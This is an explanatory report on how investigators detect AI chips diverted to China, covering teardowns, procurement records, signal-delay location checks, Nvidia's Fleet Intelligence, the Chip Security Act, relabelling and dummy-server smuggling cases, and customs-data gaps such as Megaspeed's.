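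In a teardown of this kind, engineers remove the packaging to expose the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. They photograph it, cut through it and measure the transistors and wiring under an electron microscope. Two foundries that both advertise a "7-nanometre" process will shape and space these features differently, so engineers can compare their measurements with those of chips from a known maker to work out which foundry made the die. This mattered for the Ascend because Huawei could have bought the silicon from SMIC, a Chinese foundry that also had a 7-nanometre process.

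The measurements identify the foundry but not its customer. Identifying the customer requires comparing the circuit layout with designs the foundry has made. A foundry normally makes a custom design for one customer, so the layout can identify the buyer even if a die has no serial number. According to press reports, the Huawei die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and notified the US government. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

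In response, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping certain advanced chips to China. In January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It also told foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI processor unless evidence shows otherwise, such as a low transistor count confirmed by an approved packaging company. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

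Finding one processor can prove that chips were diverted, but not how many. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. A figure like that has to come from order and shipping records, and the teardown gave officials a reason to examine them.

A teardown of a smuggled H100 would reveal much less. TSMC is already known to make the H100 for Nvidia, and Nvidia sells the same design to many customers, so the serial number on the board would be more useful. Teardowns work best when a buyer has ordered its own design under another company's name. They also require a sample. Huawei sold the 910B to customers, but a processor it used only in its own buildings might never reach a laboratory.

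### Procurement documents

Procurement documents let investigators start with the user, whereas a component trace starts with an object and often ends before it reaches the user. Many Chinese public institutions publish their tenders and contract awards, which typically name the buyer, the supplier and the price, and often the product model and its stated purpose. Investigators search them for restricted products and servers that would contain them, then look up who owns the supplier. But the documents seldom give serial numbers, so investigators can't ask Nvidia where it first sold the chips.

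C4ADS, an American non-profit that analyses public records, has done this twice. It gets most of its funding from the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. For a New York Times investigation published in August 2024, C4ADS (2024) reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the October 2022 controls. Some of the organisations in the documents were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation. Tom's Hardware puts the value of the chips in that investigation at $6.48 million over several years.

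The second study, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In that period, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 a chip, a believable price for data-centre accelerators. The chips were often part of large orders covering many products and vendors, and the sellers were often regional companies with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

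The examples C4ADS published vary in strength. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal, but it had only published a tender and had not yet chosen a supplier. A contract at Peking University's medical campus lists restricted networking equipment, and one at Minzu University lists a facial-recognition server, but neither contract's description identifies an accelerator.

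Even a signed contract doesn't prove delivery. The supplier may fail to find the chips, or may persuade the university to accept legal ones instead. A small reseller may have promised an A100 to win the bid before it had one to sell. Investigators can look for later documents that would make sense only if the chips had arrived, such as an acceptance report, a final payment or a maintenance contract for the same server. A research paper might also describe a model trained on the hardware, although the researchers could have rented the same type of chip elsewhere.

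Delivery wouldn't prove recent smuggling either. Four A100s in a 2025 contract may have sat in a Chinese warehouse since before the October 2022 controls, or come second-hand from another data centre. Nvidia then designed the A800 for Chinese customers, and the United States didn't restrict it until a year later. Production dates could help, but contracts don't normally include them. A B200 couldn't have been imported before the controls, because it was released after them.

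C4ADS is surely right that its total understates the trade. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 8,000 times as many chips as C4ADS found, though the periods differ. Procurement documents mostly cover public institutions buying a few chips at a time. Private technology companies don't have to publish their contracts, and military buyers can keep theirs secret. Publicity may also make the method less useful, because a university that has read about C4ADS can write "AI server" in its next tender.

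### Measuring distance by signal delay

A network signal can show that a chip is near its declared address without a visit. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the accelerator a message and times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres between chip and landmark satisfies

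$$d \le \frac{200 \times t}{2} = 100t$$

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is therefore no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and equipment along the route adds delays. These delays make the limit looser but still correct. An operator who delays the reply on purpose can make a chip seem farther away, but not nearer.

The table shows the shortest possible round trip through fibre from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, using approximate straight-line distances.

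| Location of the chip | Distance (km) | Minimum round trip (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 290 | 3 |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,190 | 12 |
| Hainan, China | 1,900 | 19 |
| Hong Kong | 2,500 | 25 |
| Beijing, China | 4,350 | 43 |

One delay measurement gives only a circle that the chip must be inside. A reply within 15 milliseconds would rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, but the chip could be in either Malaysia or Thailand. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) is therefore a little misleading when it compares the idea to Apple's Find My, which puts a lost phone on a map.

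More landmarks narrow the area. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 kilometres apart, and the chip answers one in 6 milliseconds and the other in 7. It must be within 600 kilometres of the first and 700 of the second. The two circles overlap in an area about 300 kilometres wide and 830 long, which is small enough to rule out many countries but far too large to identify a building. This may reassure customers who worry about revealing the exact location of their data centres.

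The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip isn't in China, and ordinary network equipment could use up most of that time. Inspectors would need landmarks very close to the data centres. A cautious inspector would also replace 100*t* with 150*t*, because radio links and lasers between satellites carry signals faster than fibre, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 kilometres, so a landmark in Kuala Lumpur could still rule out Hainan.

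An ordinary ping shows only that some computer responded, so a front company could leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond for servers it had sent to Shenzhen. To prevent this, the landmark sends a challenge that the accelerator has to sign with its device key. If the cheap computer forwards the challenge to Shenzhen, the extra distance makes the response arrive too late.

Signing time also matters, since every millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit. Inspectors could subtract a fixed signing time, but only if they were sure that no accelerator could sign faster. Otherwise a smuggler could use the time saved to cover extra distance.

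Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a different approach, in which machines regularly check that nearby machines are still there. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid detection, so the method could reveal the theft of a few servers from a large hall, but not the removal of every server in it.

Delay checks look cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The difference may depend on whether the operator can rent existing cloud servers, as a demonstration with H100s did. Even the highest figure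 is small compared with the price of the chips, since it would buy only a few dozen AI servers.

A more serious weakness is that chips can't respond to delay checks while they are in boxes. As Avellar points out, the checks reveal little about shipping and storage, which is when Transformer says most smuggling takes place. If smugglers divert the servers before anyone switches them on, the landmark receives no signal at all. To notice the missing signal, inspectors would have to know which chips to expect and when, which again requires a list of serial numbers and buyers.

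Chips also fail to answer for innocent reasons, such as repairs or a firewall. If 1 per cent of 100,000 honestly held accelerators were offline on a given day, inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms. They would do better to look for groups of chips from the same order that stay silent for weeks, then ask for a video inspection or visit in person. Avellar recommends combining methods in this way.

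### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia said the tool was monitoring more than 100,000 accelerators. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool would let customers show which chips they have, and where, during Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers after delivery.

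TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a tool that uses an open-source program on each server to collect read-only data and send it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool supports three generations of accelerator but checks cryptographic identity only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the older generation, Hopper, so an auditor would have to rely more on what the operator's own server reports about them. The limit seems to be in the tool rather than the chips, since the H100 can sign a challenge.

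EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses communications latency to assess location. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia hasn't explained how it will verify locations in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't announced any penalty for customers who refuse.

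The requirement should make it harder for a real neocloud to sell off part of its stock unnoticed. It does much less against a front company that never installs the servers, unless Nvidia follows up when a customer fails to connect them. Honest customers have some reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get export approval.

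### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some kind of check on AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the defence bill, Eastland reports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will very probably become law, although neither chamber had voted on the final version by 4 December. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the text had changed very little.

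Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which one of the Act's sponsors offered in the House in June, contains a full version. It requires a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. This could be any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements, from an American company or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
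- location checks using signals to a trusted landmark server
- another method, or a combination, that the department finds convincing

The department chooses the requirements and can vary them by region and company, so it could implement the Act without any location signals. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would be the registry that Grunewald and Aird proposed in 2023.

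The June text can't be used to justify a kill switch, a geofence (a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a set area) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so servers that a smuggler buys there and exports illegally may have no mechanism. Chips already abroad seem to come under the Act only if someone exports or transfers them again.

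The Commerce Department would have 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to use, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue a final rule. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the duty might not apply until the end of 2027. Rehman considers these deadlines far too long. The March version that she quotes required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires only what the department itself recommends, which gives officials more room to settle for weak verification.

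The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would cost the government $12 million over 2026 to 2031, mainly for ten extra employees at BIS. That is a small staff for a registry and worldwide inspections, so companies would have to do most of the checking. The office expects private costs to stay below $214 million a year, the level at which it would have to flag them. But that estimate excludes the cost of security mechanisms required for an export licence, because nobody has a right to a licence, so it doesn't resolve the industry's complaint about cost.

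In July 2025 trade groups asked Congress for a full technical review before it legislated. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks are brittle and could introduce security flaws. It also notes that a device can easily report a false location. This is true, and it is the reason for timing a chip's signed reply instead of relying on the location it reports. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but adds that anyone running a large data centre on smuggled chips would have to fake the locations of many thousands of them.

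Foreign customers' trust is a harder problem. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI warns that foreign customers already doubt American technology. ITI objected to a version of the bill that raised the possibility of checking what a chip computes. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that it forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text does rule out requiring a kill switch or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. But a buyer in Malaysia also has to trust later American governments not to ask for more, and the bill provides for annual reviews of possible enhancements.

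Nvidia may have fewer technical doubts than its trade association. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is the only source for these conversations, and he wants the Act to pass. Still, his account fits with Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require some customers to use location software.

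*Tracking AI Chips*, an independent study, also supports location signals. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published it in September 2026. It concluded that signals were the cheapest of the options in the Act, according to Infobae, which was relaying MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review also judged signals the hardest option to evade. That may be right for installed servers, but a surprise visit to check serial numbers would be better at finding servers that never went online.

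Nvidia said publicly in early October that the authorities and the press had found only "insignificant" diversion, very little compared with the computing power China already had. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips, although nobody has found most of those chips.

The Act would help the government learn where a diverted chip is but wouldn't let it switch the chip off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which each advanced processor would have to verify a licence before it could operate. If the licence check worked, it would remove much of the incentive to smuggle chips. It would also subject foreign buyers' hardware to remote control, which the current Act explicitly does not require.

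## Removed labels, altered marks and rebuilt boards

A serial number is useful to an investigator only if it is readable and belongs to the object it is on. Weapon makers sometimes remove marks from components, and US prosecutors accuse chip smugglers of covering labels and putting serial numbers on fake machines. But they rarely remove everything that could identify the goods, so investigators can often use the marks and other details that remain.

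### Defaced weapon parts

In 2023, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined two Russian guidance kits, which add wings and steering to old unguided bombs. Both contained components with obliterated marks, including microchips, servo motors and connectors in the newer kit. CAR's *Russia develops guidance modules for air-dropped munitions* (2023) interprets this as an attempt to obstruct tracing and keep investigators from alerting the manufacturers. Electronics firms also sometimes deface chips to stop competitors from copying a circuit, and dealers in used chips do it before printing new marks. These reasons explain the defaced motors and connectors less well, so CAR is probably right.

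CAR could still identify the kit's satellite-navigation unit, the Kometa, because it had already found the same unit in three types of drone. The match identified the Russian company that makes the Kometa, but not whoever sold that company the foreign chips inside.

To identify a blank chip, investigators can look for an intact copy of the same circuit board. If the chip in the same position still has its marks, the blank one is very probably the same model. This works well for Russian weapons because Russia's arms industry uses identical sets of components in different missiles, according to Conflict Armament Research's *Ukraine*. A laboratory can also open the chip and compare its circuits with known designs, as TechInsights did with Huawei's processor, but few components justify the cost. Either way, investigators recover the maker and model but not the lot number or date code. Without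 those, the manufacturer can't narrow down the buyers, so investigators do better to trace an undamaged part from the same weapon.

Comparison also works for parts that never had a maker's name, such as the V10 gyroscopes in Houthi drones. The Jerusalem Post mentions a similar gyroscope from an Iranian drone that the US military obtained in Afghanistan, which adds to the evidence from Iraq.

Investigators can classify whole weapons in the same way. In April 2024, the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, launched a drone at the city of Gedaref. Someone who inspected one of these drones said that the serial numbers on its components had apparently been scratched off on purpose, and a Los Angeles Times reporter found none on at least two remnants of a related model. Armament Research Services' *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan* still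 sorts the drones into two models, which it describes as Emirati. But without serial numbers, investigators can't ask the manufacturer who received a particular drone.

UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2022) linked weapons from two boats that the US Navy seized in 2021 to earlier seizures because their markings and technical characteristics were consistent. A later report by the panel used the same kind of evidence to connect anti-tank missiles seized on the Omani border with Iranian production. This is weaker evidence than a serial number in a factory's records, since another producer could copy both the design and the style of marking.

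It is hard to say how often components are defaced. Hayes reports that CAR could identify the brand of more than 1,400 components in a sample of nearly 2,000 from 20 Shahed 136-type drones. The other 30 per cent or so may include defaced parts, as well as parts that burned or never had a useful mark.

A mark on a minor part can help identify who made a component when the component itself has no distinctive marks. Investigators had long suspected an Iranian company, Mado, of making the Shahed 136's engine, but the engines they examined had no distinctive marks. The European Union, Britain and the United States sanctioned Mado in December 2022, according to Conflict Armament Research's *New Evidence Confirms Identity of Iranian Drone Engine Maker* (2023). In January 2023, Conflict Armament Research found Mado's brand on the spark plug caps of two engines, and "550" on cabling inside them. The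 brand alone shows only who supplied the caps, but the cabling separately points to Mado, which calls its own engine the MD-550. The National's *Iranian engine maker conclusively linked to drones hitting Ukraine* (2023) reports that serial numbers on drone parts from Ukraine resembled those on weapons the Houthis had used against the United Arab Emirates.

Marks added later can also be useful. In north-east Syria, CAR found the same secondary mark on a wide variety of weapons recovered from Islamic State after three prison breaks. The weapons came from different sources, but the mark showed that the same group had handled them all. CAR believes that group was the Syrian National Army.

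### Dummy servers with serial numbers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro, which is not a defendant. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the real servers had already gone to China when the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where the Southeast Asian company was supposedly storing its purchases.

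Some of the dummies were in a rented warehouse for a manufacturer's audit in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of them for a US Department of Commerce inspection. Beforehand, one defendant and a broker allegedly removed labels and serial number stickers and attached them to the dummies and their boxes.

Tom's Hardware reports that the stickers came from the real servers. The Justice Department didn't say in its announcement where they came from, and they could have been copies. If they did come from the real servers, an investigator who found one of those servers in China would see no printed serial number. But the investigator could still get electronic numbers from the server's management controller or the driver, and the manufacturer could match those to the machine that was supposed to be in the warehouse.

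The stickers were meant to defeat an inventory check. An inspector who asks to see servers with randomly chosen serial numbers can discover that some are missing, but not if the owner has replaced each missing server with a dummy bearing the right number. The Justice Department doesn't say whether the manufacturer's auditors were fooled, and it describes the preparations for the Commerce inspection only as an attempt.

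An inspector could expose such dummies by switching them on. If 10 per cent of the machines were dummies, testing 20 at random would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). In a warehouse containing only dummies, a single test would be enough. Many servers have a management controller that needs only power, so an inspector could test them even if the owner objects that they are packed for later installation. A signed answer from the accelerators to a challenge would be better evidence, provided the inspector makes sure that nobody can forward the challenge to a real server elsewhere.

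Prosecutors describe evidence from surveillance cameras and encrypted messages, not from the stickers. The cameras recorded the two men preparing the dummies. In the messages, the defendants discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide this from the manufacturer's compliance team. The messages connected the purchases to their destinations, which even a genuine serial number could not have done. These remain allegations, and the announcement doesn't explain what first made investigators suspicious.

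### The SANDKYAN labels

In the Texas case, announced in December 2025, smugglers allegedly disguised real hardware. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, describes workers in a New Jersey warehouse replacing or covering Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN". Agents could find no company by that name. The new labels had their own product numbers, serial numbers and barcodes, and described accelerator baseboards, large boards that hold eight accelerators each, as an "Adapter Group".

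The disguise was meant to get the goods past export checks. Filings for a series of shipments to Canada listed the goods as adapters that needed no licence and left the export classification blank. An officer who compared the boxes with the paperwork would have found that they matched. Agents believe that at least one shipment reached Hong Kong this way in March 2025. Removing a label normally risks voiding the owner's warranty, but Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so a smuggler has little to lose.

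Agents learned of the goods in May 2025. A representative of the logistics company that ran the warehouse had seen "Nvidia" on the contents of earlier shipments and had taken photographs. He also gave agents delivery orders, whose shipping numbers had the same format as those in the workers' group chat. An undercover agent then visited, and a worker told him that the relabelling was for "export purposes". Discarded packaging contained two bills of lading that named an American retailer as the seller.

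*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a second BIS agent's statement, lists among the detained goods 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards and 23 more whose model agents couldn't determine because of the altered labels. The smugglers believed that someone had stolen the goods, and they sent people to check them before paying for their return. These people had a list of 91 H200 baseboards and 43 "A100 GPU modules". If "modules" here means baseboards, the 23 unidentified ones were probably A100s, since 20 and 23 make 43. Fox doesn't draw this conclusion, and agents would need to read the boards' electronic identifiers to confirm it.

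The list also illustrates a general difficulty for smugglers. Someone has to keep a record of the real product so that the buyer knows what is under the false label. The people checking the goods carried photographs of Nvidia's labels and of the relabelled boards, and investigators could use those photographs just as easily.

The false labels also helped agents connect shipments. Agents inferred what was in the March consignment to Hong Kong partly because its paperwork used the same false description. After they detained the goods in New Jersey, an employee of a Virginia company received hundreds of SANDKYAN labels from Hong Kong, identical to those in the warehouse. As with the mark on the Syrian weapons, an added label revealed a connection that the original marks couldn't. The Wire China counts five instances in which investigators uncovered shipments.

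The employee was cooperating with BIS. He had removed the Nvidia labels from another consignment, as instructed, and given the labels to agents, who then tracked the goods to a different New Jersey warehouse. By then the pallet had labels for "contactor controllers". The declared destination changed from Germany to Taiwan after agents visited, but the quantity stayed the same. The instructions to the employee mentioned 85 packages, the later shipping documents listed 85 "PCIE modules", and agents found 85 A100s when they opened the boxes.

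A Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling in the wider investigation, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The two complaints concern other defendants, and the claims in them are still allegations.

### Processors on new boards

Changing a label leaves the hardware unchanged, but in board rework a technician removes the processor from its circuit board and solders it onto another. The old board keeps its printed serial number and InfoROM data. If the replacement board has its own number, the driver will report that instead. An investigator who looks up the new number may find a different sale or none.

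Identifiers in or on the processor move with it. These include the marks on the package, unless someone has removed them, and the secret key behind the device certificate. The UUID should also stay the same if Nvidia derives it from the silicon. But Nvidia can use these identifiers to recover the original serial number only if it recorded them with that number when it made the board. The A100 is harder to trace than the H100 because it predates the confidential-computing feature for which Nvidia issues these certificates.

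Rework can be an ordinary repair, since a damaged board may carry a working processor, but it can also turn one product into another. In late 2023, technology news sites reported that Chinese workshops were moving processors from RTX 4090 gaming cards to boards better suited to servers. This shows that the work is feasible on a commercial scale, at least for gaming cards.

It isn't publicly known how often smuggled data-centre accelerators are reworked. Rework isn't alleged in either American case. PC Gamer's *Million dollar GPU counterfeiting ring busted by Chinese police* describes 22 arrests over a simpler fraud, in which a gang allegedly cleaned and repackaged graphics cards used for cryptocurrency mining and sold them as new. It isn't surprising that few cases come to light, because an inspector who reads only the label on a reworked board will see nothing unusual.

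### Why matching identifiers are stronger evidence

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a board has another board's label. (The figures here are invented.) Nvidia confirms that the number on the label exists. It would do so for 99 per cent of boards with the correct label, but also for 90 per cent of those with a swapped label, because smugglers use real numbers. The inspector's estimate therefore falls only slightly, to about 19 per cent.

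The inspector then switches the board on, and the electronic serial number matches the label. If 98 per cent of boards with their original labels and 5 per cent of boards with swapped labels would pass this test, the chance that the label was swapped falls to about 1 per cent. Finally, Nvidia's manufacturing records link the accelerator's certificate to the same serial number. If 98 per cent of boards with their original labels would pass this test, but only 2 per cent of the boards with swapped labels that passed the previous one, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000.

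A matching sticker on the carton would have been much less useful than the electronic number. Anyone who swaps the label on a board can easily swap the one on its box, so perhaps 95 per cent of swapped boards would have matching stickers. A match would therefore lower the suspicion only from 19 to 18 per cent. Likewise, the SANDKYAN labels, packing lists and export filings agreed with one another because the smugglers controlled all of them. Agreement is strong evidence when a smuggler could have produced it only by deceiving several unconnected parties, or by altering both a label and the silicon.

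Inventing a consistent history afterwards is also difficult. After BIS detained the New Jersey goods, the alleged conspirators discussed presenting the Virginia company as the customer. According to Fox, their notes listed missing contracts and correspondence, a shell company that wouldn't survive scrutiny and equipment whose purchase they couldn't explain. One defendant pointed out that the dates on some documents would be wrong.

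A mismatch is less conclusive than a match. If authorised repairs left 2 per cent of 1,000 legitimate boards with mismatched numbers, an inspector would find 20 mismatches unrelated to diversion, perhaps more than the number of diverted boards. The next step after finding a mismatch is to ask for repair records. The table shows what investigators can still compare after each kind of alteration.

| Alteration | Identifiers removed | Identifiers left | Useful comparison |
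|---|---|---|---|
| Marks removed from a weapon component | Maker, model, lot or serial number, date code | Shape, circuit layout, marks on nearby parts | An intact example of the same assembly |
| False brand label on an accelerator board | Printed model and serial number | Electronic serial number, device certificate if the model has one, quantity shipped | Electronic number with the maker's sales records; quantity with purchase records |
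| Real serial number on a dummy server | Printed number on the real server, if someone took its sticker | Electronic identifiers in the real server; none that work in the dummy | Sticker with the number the machine reports when switched on |
| Processor moved to another board | Old board's serial number and InfoROM data | Package marks, device key, probably the UUID | Processor's identity and board number with the maker's production records |
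| Goods repacked in plain boxes | Carton label and named recipient | All marks on the goods themselves | Contents with the export declaration |
| Used card sold as new | Original packaging and visible wear | Board serial number, running hours if the card records them | Production date and hours with the seller's description |

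## Using customs and inventory figures to find missing AI chips

Serial numbers and certificates are useful once someone has found the hardware. To learn whether chips are missing, investigators can compare how many went into a country or company with how many are still there. They have tried this with Malaysia's trade figures, records of single shipments and the stock of one company, Megaspeed.

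### Malaysia's imports

Taiwan builds much of the world's AI hardware, so its export figures give an early sign of where the chips are going. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Taiwan exported $2.74 billion of GPUs (graphics processing units, which include Nvidia's accelerators) to Malaysia in April 2025, a monthly record. Exports from January to April came to $6.45 billion, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

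These figures reached the press through a post on X, and the label "GPUs" is probably too specific, because Taiwan's trade agency publishes only four-digit customs headings, and the one for computers covers cheap laptops as well as AI servers. Still, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $161 million in March 2024 to $2.4 billion in March 2025, a 15-fold increase that laptops alone surely don't explain.

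Data-centre construction could explain much of the rise. At $34,000 an accelerator, about the average in Megaspeed's import records, $6.45 billion would buy roughly 190,000 accelerators. If each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, running them all would take 285 to 380 megawatts, or several large data centres. That is plausible in a construction boom, but only if the buildings opened about as fast as the servers arrived. Investigators could check this against the data centres' electricity use, although that would miss servers still in boxes. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules would supply both figures, but in late 2026 the government still had no count of the imported chips to compare with Taiwan's.

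The timing of the exports is also weak evidence of diversion. TrendForce notes that exports began to climb in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls on China. Diversion could explain the rise, but demand for AI chips was also growing in most places then. In the spring of 2025, importers had another reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule, due to take effect in May, would have limited how many chips Malaysia could buy.

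Construction and diversion can also happen together. A real cloud company may keep some of its servers and send the rest to China, and the import figures would include all of them.

### Matching the two legs of a shipment

C4ADS also searched Southeast Asian trade data for its 2026 study. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight accelerators.

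Commercial data companies collect and sell customs declarations from some countries. A declaration typically includes the date, seller, buyer and quantity, and a description in the trader's own words, which may name the chip model.

In an invented example, a Vietnamese company imports 37 boards described as "GPU H100 80GB" from Taiwan. Three weeks later, a company with the same name exports 37 boards with the same description to a trader in Hong Kong. Researchers can find this pair by searching the descriptions for restricted models, then looking for companies that are the buyer in one record and the seller in another. Spellings of a company's name can vary between records, so an address or tax number helps. A match on 37 boards is better evidence than a match on eight, because accelerators often come in eights. If the boards pass to another company inside Vietnam before export, the names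 no longer match, and only the description, quantity and dates connect the import to the export.

The second leg is the incriminating one because a restricted chip needs a US licence to go to Hong Kong, whichever shipment it arrived in. Researchers therefore don't have to prove that the same 37 boards appear in both legs. They need the first leg to find out who supplied the exporter. To show a violation, they would still have to rule out that the customs record describes the goods wrongly or omits a licence.

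Smugglers probably had little reason to lie about restricted chips, since other countries' customs services don't enforce American export rules, and Malaysia didn't require a permit to re-export American AI chips until July 2025. Smugglers there now have a reason to write "computer parts" instead, so the method will probably find fewer smuggled chips. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. At $30,000 each, $13.4 million buys about 450 chips.

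### The gap in Megaspeed's stock

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips, with Alibaba among its customers. It was formerly 7Road International, which came out of a Chinese gaming business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. In December 2025 Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to estimate that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, since 2023. More than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, Thairath Online reports. Nvidia's own inspectors had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equal to about 86,000 GPUs, according to a passage from Bloomberg quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference is

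$$136{,}000 - 86{,}000 = 50{,}000$$

or 37 per cent of the imports. There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Possible explanation | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The GPUs were in warehouses | A count by serial number at every warehouse on the same day |
| They arrived after Nvidia's inspection | The dates of the imports and of the inspection |
| Customs recorded some twice, for example when servers moved between Malaysia and Indonesia | Export declarations and serial numbers for the servers that moved |
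| Megaspeed imported them for someone else or resold them legally in the region | Contracts, followed by a visit to the new owner |
| The customs estimate was wrong, for example about how many GPUs each server held | Packing lists from the server makers |
| Someone sent them to China | Export records, or the same serial numbers in China |

Some evidence supports the first explanation. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that American visitors found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders "still in boxes" at a Malaysian technology park. The second could also account for part of the gap, because Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. If Nvidia had finished counting by then, the unexplained gap falls to about 32,000 chips.

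The published figures aren't quite consistent, though. Crypto News Navigator, relaying the December report, says that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs at the data centres. If the count of 86,000 came from those visits, about 80,000 of the GPUs were older models. But the customs data include fewer than 68,000 older GPUs, since more than half of the 136,000 were Blackwells. The counts may come from different dates. Or the customs data may be missing some imports, which would make the gap larger than 50,000.

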